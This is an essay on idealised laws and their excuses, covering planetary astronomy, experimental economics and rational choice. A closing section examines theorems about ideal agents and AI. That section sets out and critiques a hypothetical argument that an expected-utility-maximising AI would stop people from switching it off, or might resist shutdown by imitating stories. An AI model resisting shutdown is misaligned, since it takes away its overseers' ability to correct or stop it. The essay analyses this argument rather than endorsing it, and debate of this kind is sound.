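Astronomers twice used the same excuse to defend Newton's laws. In the early nineteenth century they found that Uranus was straying from its calculated path, and by the 1840s it was off by about two minutes of arc, a fifteenth of the Moon's apparent width. Some wondered whether gravity followed a different rule so far from the Sun. Urbain Le Verrier in Paris and John Couch Adams in Cambridge assumed instead that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and each calculated where it should be. On 23 September 1846 Johann Galle in Berlin searched near the position Le Verrier had calculated and found Neptune within a degree of it.

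Less than three weeks later, William Lassell discovered Neptune's moon Triton, whose orbit allowed astronomers to work out Neptune's mass without using Uranus. Neptune had only about half the mass that Le Verrier had calculated, but it was closer to Uranus than he thought, and its pull did account for the errors.

In 1859 Le Verrier reported that the point of Mercury's orbit nearest the Sun was moving round by 38 seconds of arc per century more than the known planets could explain (later astronomers made it 43). He proposed that a planet, or a swarm of smaller bodies, was circling the Sun inside Mercury's orbit. Edmond Lescarbault, a country doctor, then told him he had seen a small dark disc cross the Sun. Le Verrier believed him, and the supposed planet became known as Vulcan. But Le Verrier estimated that the object had only about a seventeenth of Mercury's mass, far too little to produce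 the effect. A planet at half Mercury's distance from the Sun would need at least Mercury's mass to do so.

A planet of that size should have been visible during a total eclipse. Two American astronomers thought they saw one in 1878, but others who looked found nothing, and photographs that the Lick Observatory took at eclipses between 1901 and 1908 showed no such planet. In November 1915 Albert Einstein calculated from general relativity that, even without any other planets, the nearest point of Mercury's orbit should advance on each orbit by an angle of

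6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²)),

where G is the gravitational constant, M the mass of the Sun, c the speed of light, a the orbit's average radius and e a measure of how elongated it is. For Mercury this comes to 43 seconds of arc per century.

Pietroski and Rey's requirement handles both cases well. A planet reflects light and pulls on everything near it, so astronomers could check each excuse against something other than the error it was meant to explain. They found Neptune but not Vulcan, so by Pietroski and Rey's rule "Mercury moves as Newton's laws predict, unless something interferes" was unacceptable.

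But Le Verrier's second excuse was not empty. He said roughly where Vulcan would be and how heavy it was, other astronomers knew how to look for it, and most eventually gave up on it. The excuse would have become empty if Vulcan's defenders had claimed after every failed search that the planet was darker than they had thought, with no reason except that nobody had seen it. The excuse was wrong but honest, because in 1859, thirteen years after Neptune was discovered, another unseen planet was a reasonable guess.

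Astronomers had to test the opposite excuse, that the law itself was wrong, in the same way. Asaph Hall suggested in 1894 that gravity might weaken with distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of exactly 2. This fitted Mercury's motion, but it implied a motion of the Moon's orbit that later calculations ruled out.

### Economics and its alibis

Economists have long compared their excuses to those of physicists. Lionel Robbins, quoted in Keil's *How the Ceteris Paribus Laws of Physics Lie*, complained that nobody would think the laws of mechanics invalid because an earthquake had interrupted an experiment. He was right, but physicists can check seismographs for the earthquake and repeat the experiment the next day. The comparison helps economists only if they can do something similar.

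Daniel Hausman, a philosopher of economics, set out what this would take in *The Inexact and Separate Science of Economics* (1992). He thought that people may accept an inexact generalisation as a law if it meets four conditions:

- it is *lawlike*, so that it is more than a summary of coincidences;
- it is *reliable*, which means that in some range of cases it usually holds once people allow for known interferences;
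- it is *refinable*, so that adding specific qualifications makes it more reliable or extends its range;
- it is *excusable*, which means that when it fails, people can usually identify what interfered.

A generalisation can be reliable even if most actual cases do not fit it. Kowalenko's example is "sea turtles have long lives, other things being equal". In one study, predators ate an average of 31% of green turtle hatchlings within an hour of their entering the sea, and most sea turtles die young. The claim is still reasonable, because it concerns how long turtles live if nothing eats them, and those that escape predators do live long. By contrast, "spherical bodies conduct electricity" cannot be usefully refined. Adding "if they are made of metal" makes it reliable, but only because metal bodies conduct electricity whatever their shape.

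Hans Albert, a German philosopher influenced by Popper, thought that much of economics failed such tests. In a 1963 essay he criticised neoclassical economists, who explain prices by the choices of well-informed, self-interested people. He accused them of "Model Platonism", by which he meant protecting their models from experience and treating them as if they were truths about an ideal world. One of his targets was the law of demand, the claim that people buy less of a product when its price rises, provided that their tastes, their incomes and the prices of other products stay the same.

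This clause lists the disturbing factors, but it is only as definite as the vaguest of them. Suppose a city raises its bus fare from £2 to £2.50 and sells more tickets than before. An economist could say that a rail strike began that week, which anyone can check. Or the economist could say that people's tastes had shifted towards buses. If the only evidence for the shift is that they bought more tickets, an appeal to tastes can excuse any result.

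Albert's criticism applies to how some economists defended the law of demand, not to the law itself, which the mosquito net experiment put to a real test. A more recent paper, *On ceteris paribus laws in economics (and elsewhere)* (2012), makes a similar complaint about present practice. It argues that economists use the ceteris paribus clause to keep disturbing factors out of a theory, but tend to keep them in when they specify the clause poorly.

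### "It has never really been tried"

People make the same kind of excuse in politics. A socialist may respond to the failures of the Soviet Union by saying that real socialism has never been tried, and a libertarian may say the same of a truly free market after a financial crisis. Both may well be right. The Soviet Union was not socialist if socialism requires workers to control their workplaces democratically, and no modern country has done without taxes, tariffs and subsidies. But the fact that nobody has tried a system is not evidence that it would work, just as the lack of frictionless ice is not evidence that a puck would keep its speed on it.

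Critics often call such answers examples of the "no true Scotsman" fallacy, named by the philosopher Antony Flew. He imagined a Scotsman who reads about a sex criminal in Brighton and declares that no Scotsman would do such a thing. The next day the man reads about a worse one in Aberdeen and decides that no *true* Scotsman would. His mistake is to change the definition of "Scotsman" because of the counterexample. Saying that no true vegetarian eats beef is not a fallacy, because the accepted meaning of "vegetarian" already rules out eating beef.

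It therefore matters whether people said the conditions were wrong before or after the failure. Rosa Luxemburg, a Marxist revolutionary, wrote in 1918 that without free elections and a free press the Bolsheviks' rule would turn into the dictatorship of a few politicians. The libertarian congressman Ron Paul warned in 2003 that the American government's privileges for two mortgage companies, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, were inflating house prices and would end in a crash. Both spoke beforehand, so neither was inventing an excuse after the event. The defence is weaker when it comes from people who admired the Soviet economy or American finance until it collapsed, and only then said that it wasn't real socialism or a real free market.

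Both sides can also meet Pietroski and Rey's requirement, perhaps too easily. There is plenty of independent evidence that civil war and foreign hostility harmed the Soviet Union, and that central banks and subsidies influence markets. But every country has had some hostile neighbours or some subsidies, so anyone can cite them after any failure, as with the molecular structure of the marbles. Hüttemann's requirement is harder to meet because it calls for evidence that results improve as the interference gets weaker.

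Evidence from imperfect conditions exists, but it only bears on ideals that somebody has defined. When Germany reunified in 1990, output per person in the East's planned economy was less than half of that in the West, which counts against state ownership and central planning. A socialist who wants workers to run their own firms can fairly reply that East German workers didn't run theirs, but she then needs evidence about firms that workers do run. Russia's output fell by roughly 40% in the 1990s, after the government freed most prices and sold off state companies, which counts against rapid privatisation. A libertarian can fairly reply that Russia lacked reliable courts and secure property, but she must then either concede that markets need an effective state or explain what else would provide these things. Neither comparison is a clean experiment, and the theory of the second best implies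 that a partial move towards either ideal could make matters worse even if the ideal itself were good.

A simple check on both sides is whether they apply the same standard to successes as to failures. Someone who says the Soviet Union was not socialist can't also credit socialism with Soviet industrialisation or the first satellite. Likewise, someone who says no market has ever been free can't credit the free market with the growth of Hong Kong, where the government owned nearly all the land and housed almost half the population.

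A claim about an ideal society differs from a claim about what happens when people try to build one. If many attempts at worker control end in rule by officials, or many attempts at deregulation end with large companies writing the rules, the claim about the ideal may still be true. But the failed attempts are direct evidence about the policy, because its supporters are proposing another attempt.

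## What have experiments shown about frictionless markets and rational people?

Twenty-five years before Albert accused economists of protecting their models from experience, the British economist Terence Hutchison made a similar complaint. In *The Significance and Basic Postulates of Economic Theory* (1938), he demanded that any economic proposition presented as empirical be conceivably testable, or logically reducible to propositions that are. The word "conceivably" shows that he required only falsifiability in principle.

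### Hutchison and Friedman

Hutchison criticised the way economists used the phrase "other things being equal". Alfred Marshall, who wrote the standard British textbook of the time, had explained that an economist studies one cause at a time and shuts the disturbing ones "in a pound called Caeteris Paribus" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). A pound is an enclosure for stray animals. Hutchison objected that economists seldom said which causes they were setting aside. He would allow the phrase only for generalisations that usually hold and have clearly specified kinds of exception. He also attacked the assumption that people foresee the results of their choices perfectly, and wanted economists to find out how people form their expectations.

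In *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, the opening essay of his collection *Essays in Positive Economics* (1953), Milton Friedman argued that economists should judge a theory by whether its predictions hold for the things it is meant to explain, not by whether its assumptions are realistic. He also claimed that the most important theories have "wildly inaccurate" assumptions, because they leave out everything that makes no difference to the prediction.

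Friedman was thinking mainly of a dispute about firms. Textbooks assume that a firm increases its output until one more unit would cost as much to make as it would bring in. When economists asked businessmen how they set prices and output, many did not describe doing this, and some economists concluded that the theory was wrong. Friedman considered the interviews largely irrelevant. He compared firms to an expert billiard player, who makes shots *as if* he had solved the equations for the balls' paths. The player has probably never seen the equations, but they still predict his shots well.

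Friedman also used the example of Galileo's law of falling bodies, which gives the distance a body falls in a vacuum. The law works well for a heavy ball dropped from a roof and badly for a feather, although both fall through the same air. He concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether air is "close enough" to a vacuum before trying the formula. In the notation used earlier for error bounds, the distance from the ideal, d, is the same for both, but K is much larger for the feather, so Friedman was right that d alone does not determine how well the formula works.

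Friedman's critics argued that he concluded too much from this. Paul Samuelson replied in 1963 that a theory's assumptions are among its own consequences, so anyone who predicts lower prices because firms maximise profits has made two claims that could be false. Hausman compared following Friedman's advice to buying a used car after a test drive without looking under the bonnet. The car may have run well, but the buyer wants to know how it will run on other roads. Mäki's *Unrealistic assumptions and unnecessary confusions* describes Friedman's essay as a mixture of ambiguous and inconsistent claims that readers can combine into several different positions.

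Friedman and Hutchison agreed that a theory must make predictions that could fail, but they differed over whether economists also need to examine its assumptions. Hausman's car example suggests that they do when they apply a theory in circumstances where it hasn't been tried, because a record of good predictions does not show which conditions they depended on. To find that out, somebody has to change the conditions and observe what happens.

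### Smith's trading games

According to standard theory, a competitive market settles at the price where the quantity buyers want equals the quantity sellers offer. Textbooks derive this by assuming that there are too many traders for any one of them to influence the price, and that all of them know everything relevant about the market. No real market meets these conditions. Smith (1962), in *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior*, reported ten experiments, most of them with classes of undergraduates, in which neither condition held.

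Smith divided each class at random into buyers and sellers of an imaginary good. Every buyer received a card with the most she could pay for a unit, and every seller a card with the least he could accept. Nobody saw anyone else's card. Anyone could then raise a hand and call out an offer to buy or sell, and anyone on the other side could accept it. The market closed after five to ten minutes, then reopened for another "day" with the same cards. The students earned nothing, but Smith asked them to think of the gap between the price and the number on their card as profit.

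His first experiment had eleven buyers, with limits from $3.25 down to $0.75 in steps of 25 cents, and eleven sellers, with minimums from $0.75 up to $3.25. At $1.50, eight buyers would buy but only four sellers would sell, so the buyers should bid the price up. At $2.00, six buyers and six sellers would trade, so the theory predicts six sales at that price.

The rules did not guarantee this result. The buyer with the $3.25 card could have bought from the seller with the $3.25 card, the $3.00 buyer from the $3.00 seller, and so on, giving eleven sales at eleven different prices. Nobody would have gained anything, whereas the theory's six predicted sales produce a total gain of $7.50.

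The average price was $1.80 on the first day and $1.86, $2.02, $2.03 and $2.03 on the next four. Smith measured the spread by the standard deviation of prices around the predicted price. The spread fell from about 24 cents on the first day to 7 cents on the fifth, when exactly six sales took place. The table compares this experiment with four of his others.

| Special feature | Predicted price | Average on first day | Average on last day |
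|---|---|---|---|
| None (first experiment) | $2.00 | $1.80 | $2.03 |
| Graduate students of economics | $3.125 | $3.12 | $3.12 |
| All sellers could accept $4 or less | $10.75 | $5.29 | $10.90 |
| All sellers had the same minimum, $3.10 | $3.10 | $3.53 | $3.32 |
| Only sellers could call out prices | $2.25 | $2.50 | $2.12 |

The result in the third row is the most impressive. All twelve sellers would accept $4, and many sold cheaply on the first day. But seventeen buyers competed for the twelve units until the price had doubled, and by the fourth day it was within 15 cents of the prediction.

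Two of the experiments did not go as predicted. When all the sellers had the same minimum of $3.10, the price stayed about 20 cents above it, even after Smith reduced demand. At $3.10 a seller makes no profit, so he has no particular reason to sell. Smith suspected that imaginary profits made this problem worse, so he repeated the experiment with real money and a small payment, apparently 5 cents, for each sale. By the third day every sale was at $3.10. The discrepancy disappeared once he removed the disturbing factor he had identified, which supports his explanation better than the argument alone would have.

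The other market where the prediction failed was run like an ordinary shop, where sellers name prices and buyers accept or refuse them. Five buyers paid between $2.69 and $2.80 on the first day, then saw others buy for as little as $2.00. They refused high prices from then on, and the average price stayed below the prediction. When Smith let buyers call out prices as well, the average moved to $2.23 and then $2.29. This was a single experiment, and Smith called for more experiments before anyone relied on the result.

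An older experiment also showed that the rules of trading matter. In 1948 Edward Chamberlin reported that Harvard students who walked around a room and bargained privately in pairs typically made more sales, at lower prices, than the theory predicted. Smith, who had taken part in one of these sessions, made all offers public in his own experiments and let students trade for several days so that they could learn.

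Smith concluded that a market can reach the competitive price with a few dozen poorly informed traders, as long as they do not collude and every offer and sale is public. The textbook conditions were therefore stronger than necessary. This supports Friedman, because the prediction was good even though the assumptions of huge numbers of traders and perfect knowledge were badly wrong. But Smith had to vary the conditions to learn which ones mattered, and someone who had looked only at the theory's successes would not have expected the shop to behave differently.

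Smith pointed out that supply and demand in his markets stayed the same from day to day, which gave them an advantage over real ones. His traders also could not buy in order to resell. In 1988 he and two colleagues, Gerry Suchanek and Arlington Williams, let people trade an asset that paid dividends for a fixed number of periods. The asset's value was easy to calculate, but its price often rose far above that value and then crashed.

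The original experiments also do not show that traders are rational. In 1993 Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder replaced the people with computer programs that made random offers and were barred only from trading at a loss. These markets still captured nearly all the possible gains from trade. The rules may therefore largely explain Smith's results, since they let the buyers with the highest limits outbid the others whether or not anyone is thinking carefully.

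### The Coase theorem

Suppose a factory saves £100 a day by polluting a river, and the pollution costs a laundry downstream £150 a day. If the laundry has a legal right to clean water, the factory will not offer enough for permission to pollute. If the factory has a right to pollute, the laundry can pay it between £100 and £150 a day to stop. The river ends up clean either way, and the law determines only who pays. Ronald Coase made this argument in "The Problem of Social Cost" (1960). The general claim, which economists now call the Coase theorem, is that if bargaining costs nothing, people will reach the efficient outcome whoever holds the legal right.

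*Fear and Loathing in the Coase Theorem* (Coursey, Hoffman and Spitzer, 1987) states the Coase theorem as two predictions, that a change in legal liability will leave production and consumption unchanged and that perfectly operating markets will be efficient. Coase himself was interested in the costs that make real bargaining difficult. With a thousand laundries along the river, for example, someone would have to bring them all together to agree on who pays what.

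Hoffman and Spitzer (1986), in *Experimental Tests of the Coase Theorem with Large Bargaining Groups*, list the conditions that Coase left implicit, including two parties who know each other's profits perfectly, free bargaining, free courts, and people who maximise their profit or expected utility. In 1982 they had created something close to these conditions in a laboratory. They gave each pair of students a sheet of numbered options showing how much each student would be paid. A coin toss made one student the controller, who could choose an option alone. The other could offer her part of his own payment to choose a different option, and the experimenters enforced any agreement the two signed.

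In one version the controller could take $12 for herself and leave the other student with nothing. The efficient option paid $14 in total, and a self-interested controller should agree to it only if she gets at least $12. If they split the extra $2 equally, she gets $13 and he gets $1.

Most pairs chose the option with the largest total, as the theorem predicts. But many then split the money equally, $7 each, so the controllers in those pairs gave up $5 that they could have taken without asking anybody.

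This result doesn't contradict the efficiency prediction, since $14 split in any way is still $14. In a survey of the experiments, McAdams (1998) treats whether people reach the efficient outcome separately from how legal rights affect the distribution of wealth. But the equal splits do contradict the assumption that people care only about their own money. That is awkward because economists use this assumption to explain why bargaining should be efficient. The students reached the predicted outcome, but at least some of them were not acting purely out of self-interest, and a concern for fairness might lead people away from the efficient outcome when they cannot divide the gains equally.

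Hoffman and Spitzer looked into this in 1985. In some sessions the controller won her position in a simple game instead of by a coin toss, and the experimenters told her she had earned it. Equal splits became much less common. The students seem to have thought that winning a coin toss did not entitle anyone to $12.

A later experiment counted against the idea that it makes no difference who starts with a right. In 1990 Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler gave coffee mugs to half of a class of 44 students, chosen at random, and let them trade. If the idea were right, about half of the 22 mugs should have changed hands, because the students who liked the mugs most were as likely to start without one as with one. In each of four rounds, between one and four mugs did. The typical owner wanted about $5.25 for a mug, while the typical student without one would pay less than $3.

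The cost or trouble of trading does not seem to explain why so few mugs changed hands. Before the mugs, the same students had traded tokens, which the experimenters would redeem at a stated amount that differed from student to student. The tokens changed hands almost exactly as often as the theory predicted. If trading had been too much trouble for mugs, it should have been too much trouble for tokens as well.

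A defender of the theorem can still answer that owning a mug made students value it more, so leaving the mugs where they were was efficient. This may be true, but the defender then gives up the prediction that ownership makes no difference to the outcome. The answer also makes the efficiency prediction hard to test, unless we can find out what a mug is worth to a student other than by watching what she does with it.

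Critics have a similar complaint about the phrase "transaction costs". If it means anything that prevents people from making a deal that would benefit them all, then without transaction costs they make every such deal, and the theorem is true by definition. Dan Usher titled a 1998 paper "The Coase Theorem is Tautological, Incoherent or Wrong". The tautological version has the same fault as calling ice frictionless only if pucks keep their speed on it. No failed negotiation can contradict it, because any failure counts as proof of a transaction cost.

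The remedy is again to define transaction costs without mentioning whether people reach a deal, for example as the time and money they spend on finding each other, talking, and drawing up and enforcing a contract. Under this definition the theorem can be false, and it is false in one important case. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that if a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation, and it is uncertain which of them values the good more, no voluntary procedure can guarantee an efficient result without an outside subsidy. Suppose each valuation is equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $1. Even under the best possible procedure, the two will trade only when the buyer values the good at least 25 cents more than the seller does. Some efficient trades therefore fail even with no transaction costs, because each side has a reason to misstate what the good is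 worth to them.

The students in Hoffman and Spitzer's simplest sessions could see each other's payments, so this problem did not arise. The results are good evidence that two people with full information and an enforceable contract usually find the efficient deal, but much weaker evidence about a factory and a laundry that don't know each other's accounts.

### Choosing consistently

Economists call a person rational, in a minimal sense, if her choices fit a single ranking of outcomes. The earlier example of the apple, banana and cherry showed how a cycle of choices can refute the claim that someone is rational in this sense. The same test works for anyone who spends a budget. If someone buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, economists say that she has *revealed* a preference for the first. Her choices are inconsistent if she reveals a preference for A over B, either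 directly or through a chain of other baskets, and also buys B when A would have cost less.

In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013) gave such a test to 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. Each person divided points between two accounts, X and Y, in 25 problems. The rate at which they could trade points in X for points in Y varied at random between problems, sometimes favouring X and sometimes Y. At the end, a computer picked one problem and then one account, with equal chances, and the person received 25 euro cents for every point in that account.

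Suppose someone has a budget of 100 in two of these problems. In the first, a point in X costs 1 and a point in Y costs 2, and she chooses 20 points in X and 40 in Y. In the second, the prices are reversed, and she chooses 40 points in X and 20 in Y.

| | Cost of 20 X and 40 Y | Cost of 40 X and 20 Y |
|---|---|---|
| First problem (X costs 1, Y costs 2) | **100 (chosen)** | 80 |
| Second problem (X costs 2, Y costs 1) | 80 | **100 (chosen)** |

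In the first problem she chose 20 X and 40 Y when she could have had 40 X and 20 Y plus ten more points in Y. In the second she chose 40 X and 20 Y when she could have had 20 X and 40 Y plus ten more points in X. No ranking on which more points are better than fewer fits both choices.

Almost everyone makes some mistakes over 25 problems, so a plain pass or fail is not very informative. Sydney Afriat proposed a measure of how serious the inconsistencies are. Imagine shrinking every budget to the same fraction e when asking what the person could have afforded. Formally, the choice xᵢ, made at prices pᵢ, now counts as preferred to xⱼ only if

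e · (pᵢ·xᵢ) ≥ pᵢ·xⱼ,

where pᵢ·xⱼ is what basket xⱼ would have cost at those prices. Afriat's index is the largest e, up to 1, at which no cycles remain. In the example, each rejected basket cost 80 out of 100, so the cycle disappears when e falls to 0.80, and that is the person's score. If she had chosen 30 X and 35 Y in the first problem, this basket would have cost 95 in the second. Breaking one link is enough to break the cycle, so her score would be 0.95.

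A high score means little if the problems are too easy to pass. In the example, someone who picked points at random would have a one-in-three chance of landing on the inconsistent part of each of the two budget lines, so she would contradict herself only one time in nine. But 25 problems contain 300 pairs, as well as longer cycles, so someone choosing at random would almost certainly contradict herself at least once.

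In the version published in 2014, the Dutch adults scored about 0.88 on average, whereas simulated subjects who chose at random scored about 0.65. The adults were much more consistent than chance but well short of perfect, and their scores varied widely. Younger people and those with more income or education scored higher on average.

Choi and colleagues then compared the scores with household wealth, using the score of whoever was mainly responsible for each household's finances. Among people with similar incomes, education, occupations and households, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with 15 to 19% more household wealth. This does not prove that consistent choices made these households richer, since something unmeasured might have caused both. However, the association hardly changed when the economists also controlled for further differences in preferences and beliefs.

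The wealth result also gives some reason to doubt the old excuse that a person who contradicted herself had only changed her tastes between problems. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that changing tastes can produce violations. But the problems came one after another in the same experiment, and if changing tastes were the only cause, it would be surprising for the people who made violations to be poorer than others with the same income and education.

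Perfect consistency is a low standard in other ways. Someone who puts all her points into X every time scores exactly 1, because she acts like a person who cares only about X. Yet the two accounts are equally likely to pay, so when X is twice as expensive she accepts an even chance of 50 points when she could have had an even chance of 100. The index also does not test whether someone maximises expected utility, weighing each outcome by its probability. Some theories of choice that conflict with expected utility, such as one in which people especially dislike disappointment, still imply a perfect score.

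### Knowing the distance in advance

Smith could calculate the predicted price before anyone called out an offer, because he had written the traders' limits on their cards. In an ordinary market, nobody sees the buyers' limits. If an economist inferred them from the prices people paid by assuming that supply equals demand, he would always find that supply equals demand. The experimenter would have made the same mistake if he had calculated friction from the slowing of the puck. Hoffman and Spitzer likewise knew which option paid the most before the students sat down, and Kahneman and his colleagues used tokens to measure trading costs independently of the mugs.

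The experimenters also had a definite result to look for near the ideal conditions. If the price in Smith's repeated experiment had stayed at $3.30 after he started paying real money, the lack of real payment could no longer have explained why the price differed from the theory's prediction.

Afriat's index, which researchers have since calculated for language models too, is based on the same choices that the theory is about. A high score therefore shows that someone is close to the ideal, but it doesn't confirm a further prediction. To do that, Choi and colleagues needed data on wealth. The index also measures the distance from perfect consistency without providing a value for K, so nobody can work out from a score of 0.88 alone how far a person's savings or insurance will differ from those of someone perfectly consistent.

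## What do theorems about ideal agents say about real AI systems?

Many arguments about advanced AI start from a result about a perfectly rational agent and end with a prediction about a real machine, so they have to bridge a gap like the one between a person's score on Afriat's index and her savings. A simple argument of this kind has three steps:

- An agent that always picks the option with the highest expected utility will stop people from switching it off, if stopping them costs nothing and it expects to achieve more of its goal while running.
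- Future AI systems will be close enough to such agents for this result to apply to them.
- Future AI systems will therefore stop people from switching them off when it costs them nothing.

The opening statement is a *theorem about an ideal agent*. It follows from the definition of an expected utility maximiser, so no observation can test it. If a machine let people switch it off, that would show only that the machine wasn't such an agent or that some condition of the theorem didn't hold. The next statement is an empirical *bridging claim* that real systems are, or will become, close enough to the ideal for the theorem to apply, and the conclusion is a *forecast*.

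If the bridging claim is false, the forecast can be false even though the theorem is true, or it can be true for another reason. For example, a system that learned from human writing might resist shutdown because people in stories do, without maximising anything.

A bridging claim covers both how close real systems will come to the ideal and whether that is close enough. The second is a question about error bounds.

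### Coherence arguments

The usual reason for expecting capable systems to become expected utility maximisers is that inconsistent agents lose out. Suppose the person in the earlier example, who prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry and a cherry to an apple, will pay £1 to swap any fruit for one she prefers. She starts with a cherry and £100. A trader sells her a banana for the cherry and £1, then an apple for the banana and £1, then the original cherry for the apple and £1. She now has the cherry and £97, and after 33 rounds she has only £1 left. Philosophers call this a *money pump*.

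Few people would keep an AI system that spent their money like this. In *Math for AI Safety*, Levine (2026) suggests that competition may therefore select for agents that behave as if they were maximising something, even if nobody designed them to. He adds that reinforcement learning, the main method for training AI agents, already scores their actions with a numerical reward.

However, this simple pump fails if the woman plans ahead. Suppose she knows that the trader will make three offers and leave as soon as she refuses one. After the first trade, she can see that if she accepts the second offer, she will also accept the third and end up with a cherry and £2 less. She would rather keep the banana, so she refuses. She has paid £1 for a fruit she prefers to the one she started with, so she is no worse off. Philosophers have built pumps that also work on people who plan ahead, but these rely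 on further assumptions about how people plan.

The best-known theorem in this area is one that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. It concerns preferences between lotteries, meaning options that yield various outcomes with known probabilities. Levine lists its four axioms:

- *completeness*: the agent can compare any two lotteries;
- *transitivity*: its preferences contain no cycles;
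- *continuity*: small changes in probability do not abruptly reverse a preference;
- *independence*: mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not change which the agent prefers.

If an agent's preferences satisfy all four, there is a utility function u such that the agent prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected value of u.

The proof shows how to find u. Suppose someone consistently ranks the apple above the banana and the banana above the cherry. Set u at 1 for the apple and 0 for the cherry. By continuity, there is some probability p at which she is indifferent between a banana and a gamble that gives her an apple with probability p and otherwise a cherry. If p is 0.6, then u for the banana is 0.6. By independence, she can replace the banana in any lottery with this gamble without changing how much she values the lottery. An even chance of a banana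 or a cherry is then worth the same to her as a 30% chance of an apple and otherwise a cherry. She can rank all lotteries over the three fruits by their equivalent chance of an apple.

The theorem does not show that any real agent satisfies the axioms, or that an agent who violates them will lose anything. The philosopher Elliott Thornley emphasised this in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). Writers on AI safety had often claimed that theorems show an agent that does not maximise expected utility is liable to follow a *dominated* strategy, one that is worse by the agent's own standards than another it could have followed. Thornley argued that no such theorems exist.

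Thornley's main target is completeness. Suppose a traveller has no preference between a holiday in Paris and one in Rome, and adding £10 to the Paris option would not make her prefer it. She cannot rank the two holidays. This differs from indifference, because if she were indifferent, the extra £10 would make her prefer Paris. A trader might persuade her to swap Paris plus £10 for Rome, and then Rome for Paris without the £10. She has no preference against either swap, but together they leave her £10 worse off. Thornley points out that she can protect herself by never choosing an option that is worse than one she has already turned down. She may still accept Rome, but she then refuses Paris without the £10. Her preferences remain incomplete, so no utility function represents them, but nobody can exploit her in this way.

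Some defenders replied that Thornley had defined "coherence theorem" so narrowly that nothing could qualify. One reader, in the discussion of *There are no coherence theorems*, said that critics needed a stronger case against completeness and against other possible ways of showing that an agent is exploitable. The request for more argument is fair, but the burden of proof seems to lie with anyone who forecasts that capable systems will have complete preferences. Thornley's traveller example shows that avoiding exploitation is not a sufficient reason to expect this.

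Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised a different objection in 2018. If "outcomes" can be entire histories of the universe, any behaviour maximises some utility function. For example, a robot that only twitches perfectly maximises the function that assigns 1 to the history in which it twitches exactly as it does and 0 to every other history. On this reading, no behaviour could falsify the claim that a system maximises expected utility, and the claim doesn't predict anything about what the system will do. The claim becomes falsifiable if someone specifies the outcomes in advance, for instance as sums of money or pieces of fruit, but then it is no longer obvious that capable systems will satisfy it.

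In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) replied to Shah and others who shared his view, including Richard Ngo. She argued that coherence arguments still give a reason to expect systems to become more goal-directed, which means consistently doing whatever makes certain outcomes more likely. A system that roughly pursues some outcomes and notices that it is wasting resources has a reason to change the behaviour responsible. This seems right for systems that already have something like goals and can revise their own behaviour. But the force Grace describes doesn't determine how goal-directed a system becomes, because other pressures, such as training it to follow instructions or imitate people, may be stronger.

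### AIXI

Some theorists have described an ideal agent in full instead of deriving it from axioms. In 2000 Marcus Hutter defined AIXI, an agent that learns to act well in an environment it knows nothing about. At each step it takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. It considers every environment that a computer program could simulate, and predicts what it will experience using the mixture

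ξ = Σ w(ν)·ν, with w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν)),

where ν ranges over the environments and K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies ν. An environment that takes ten bits to specify gets a weight of about one in a thousand, and one that takes twenty bits about one in a million. These weights are AIXI's *prior*, its degrees of belief before it has any evidence. AIXI then picks the action with the highest expected total of future rewards, giving less weight to distant ones. No computer can run it, because no program can carry out the calculation exactly.

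The length of a program depends on the programming language, or more precisely on the choice of universal Turing machine (an idealised computer that can run any program). This hardly matters for pure prediction. A translator between two languages has a fixed length, so switching languages changes the limit on the number of wrong predictions only by a constant.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that nothing similar holds for AIXI. Their most striking example is the *dogmatic prior*. Take any policy that a computer can follow, such as "always turn left". Then imagine an environment ν that behaves exactly like the ordinary mixture ξ as long as the agent follows this policy, but gives it zero reward for ever once it deviates. Leike and Hutter define a new prior as

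ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ,

where ε is a small positive number. While the agent obeys, ν and ξ predict the same experiences, so no evidence can distinguish them. Their weights stay at 1/(1 + ε) for ν and ε/(1 + ε) for ξ.

Suppose values run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.01. The agent is then about 99% sure that turning right would bring zero reward for ever. Even if turning right would be worth the maximum of 1 in the ordinary mixture, its expected value is less than 0.01. The agent will therefore keep turning left as long as it expects that to be worth more than 0.01, so it never learns what would happen if it turned right.

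In a task that rewards correct guesses of the next binary digit, a dogmatic AIXI can be right only a third of the time forever, while random guessing is right half the time. Leike and Hutter also consider a measure of intelligence that averages an agent's rewards over all computable environments, weighted by a prior. If AIXI has a suitably bad prior, its score under a different prior can be arbitrarily close to the minimum. Conversely, a policy of doing nothing scores close to the maximum under some prior.

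This creates an unusual problem for anyone who wants to approximate AIXI: there are many AIXIs, depending on the choice of prior, and they behave differently. Leike and Hutter prove that computable policies can score as close to any one of them as anyone likes, if only by storing that AIXI's early actions in a table. But in the earlier notation, the ideal value f(0) is not a single number c until somebody has chosen a prior. "With more computing power, AI systems will behave more like AIXI" is therefore not yet a definite bridging claim.

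Limiting the computing power does not remove the problem. Hutter also designed AIXItl, a version of AIXI that limits the length and running time of the programs it considers. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), describes a prior that prevents even AIXItl from taking any action.

One objection is that nobody would build an agent with such a contrived prior. Leike and Hutter agree that these priors are unnatural, but say nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Requiring short translators between languages does not settle the question. With ε at 0.01, a program for the ordinary machine needs only seven extra bits to run on the dogmatic one. The translator in the other direction is longer, but setting a limit on its length requires first choosing a reference machine, which is the original problem.

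Another response is to make the agent explore. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), methods such as Thompson sampling can reduce the problem. In Thompson sampling, an agent repeatedly picks one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and acts as if it were true. Leike and Hutter warn that exploration has drawbacks. An agent that tries everything will try actions it has good reason to think are disastrous. For a far-sighted agent, the prior stops mattering in the long run in certain simple environments where no mistake is permanent, but some mistakes in the real world are permanent.

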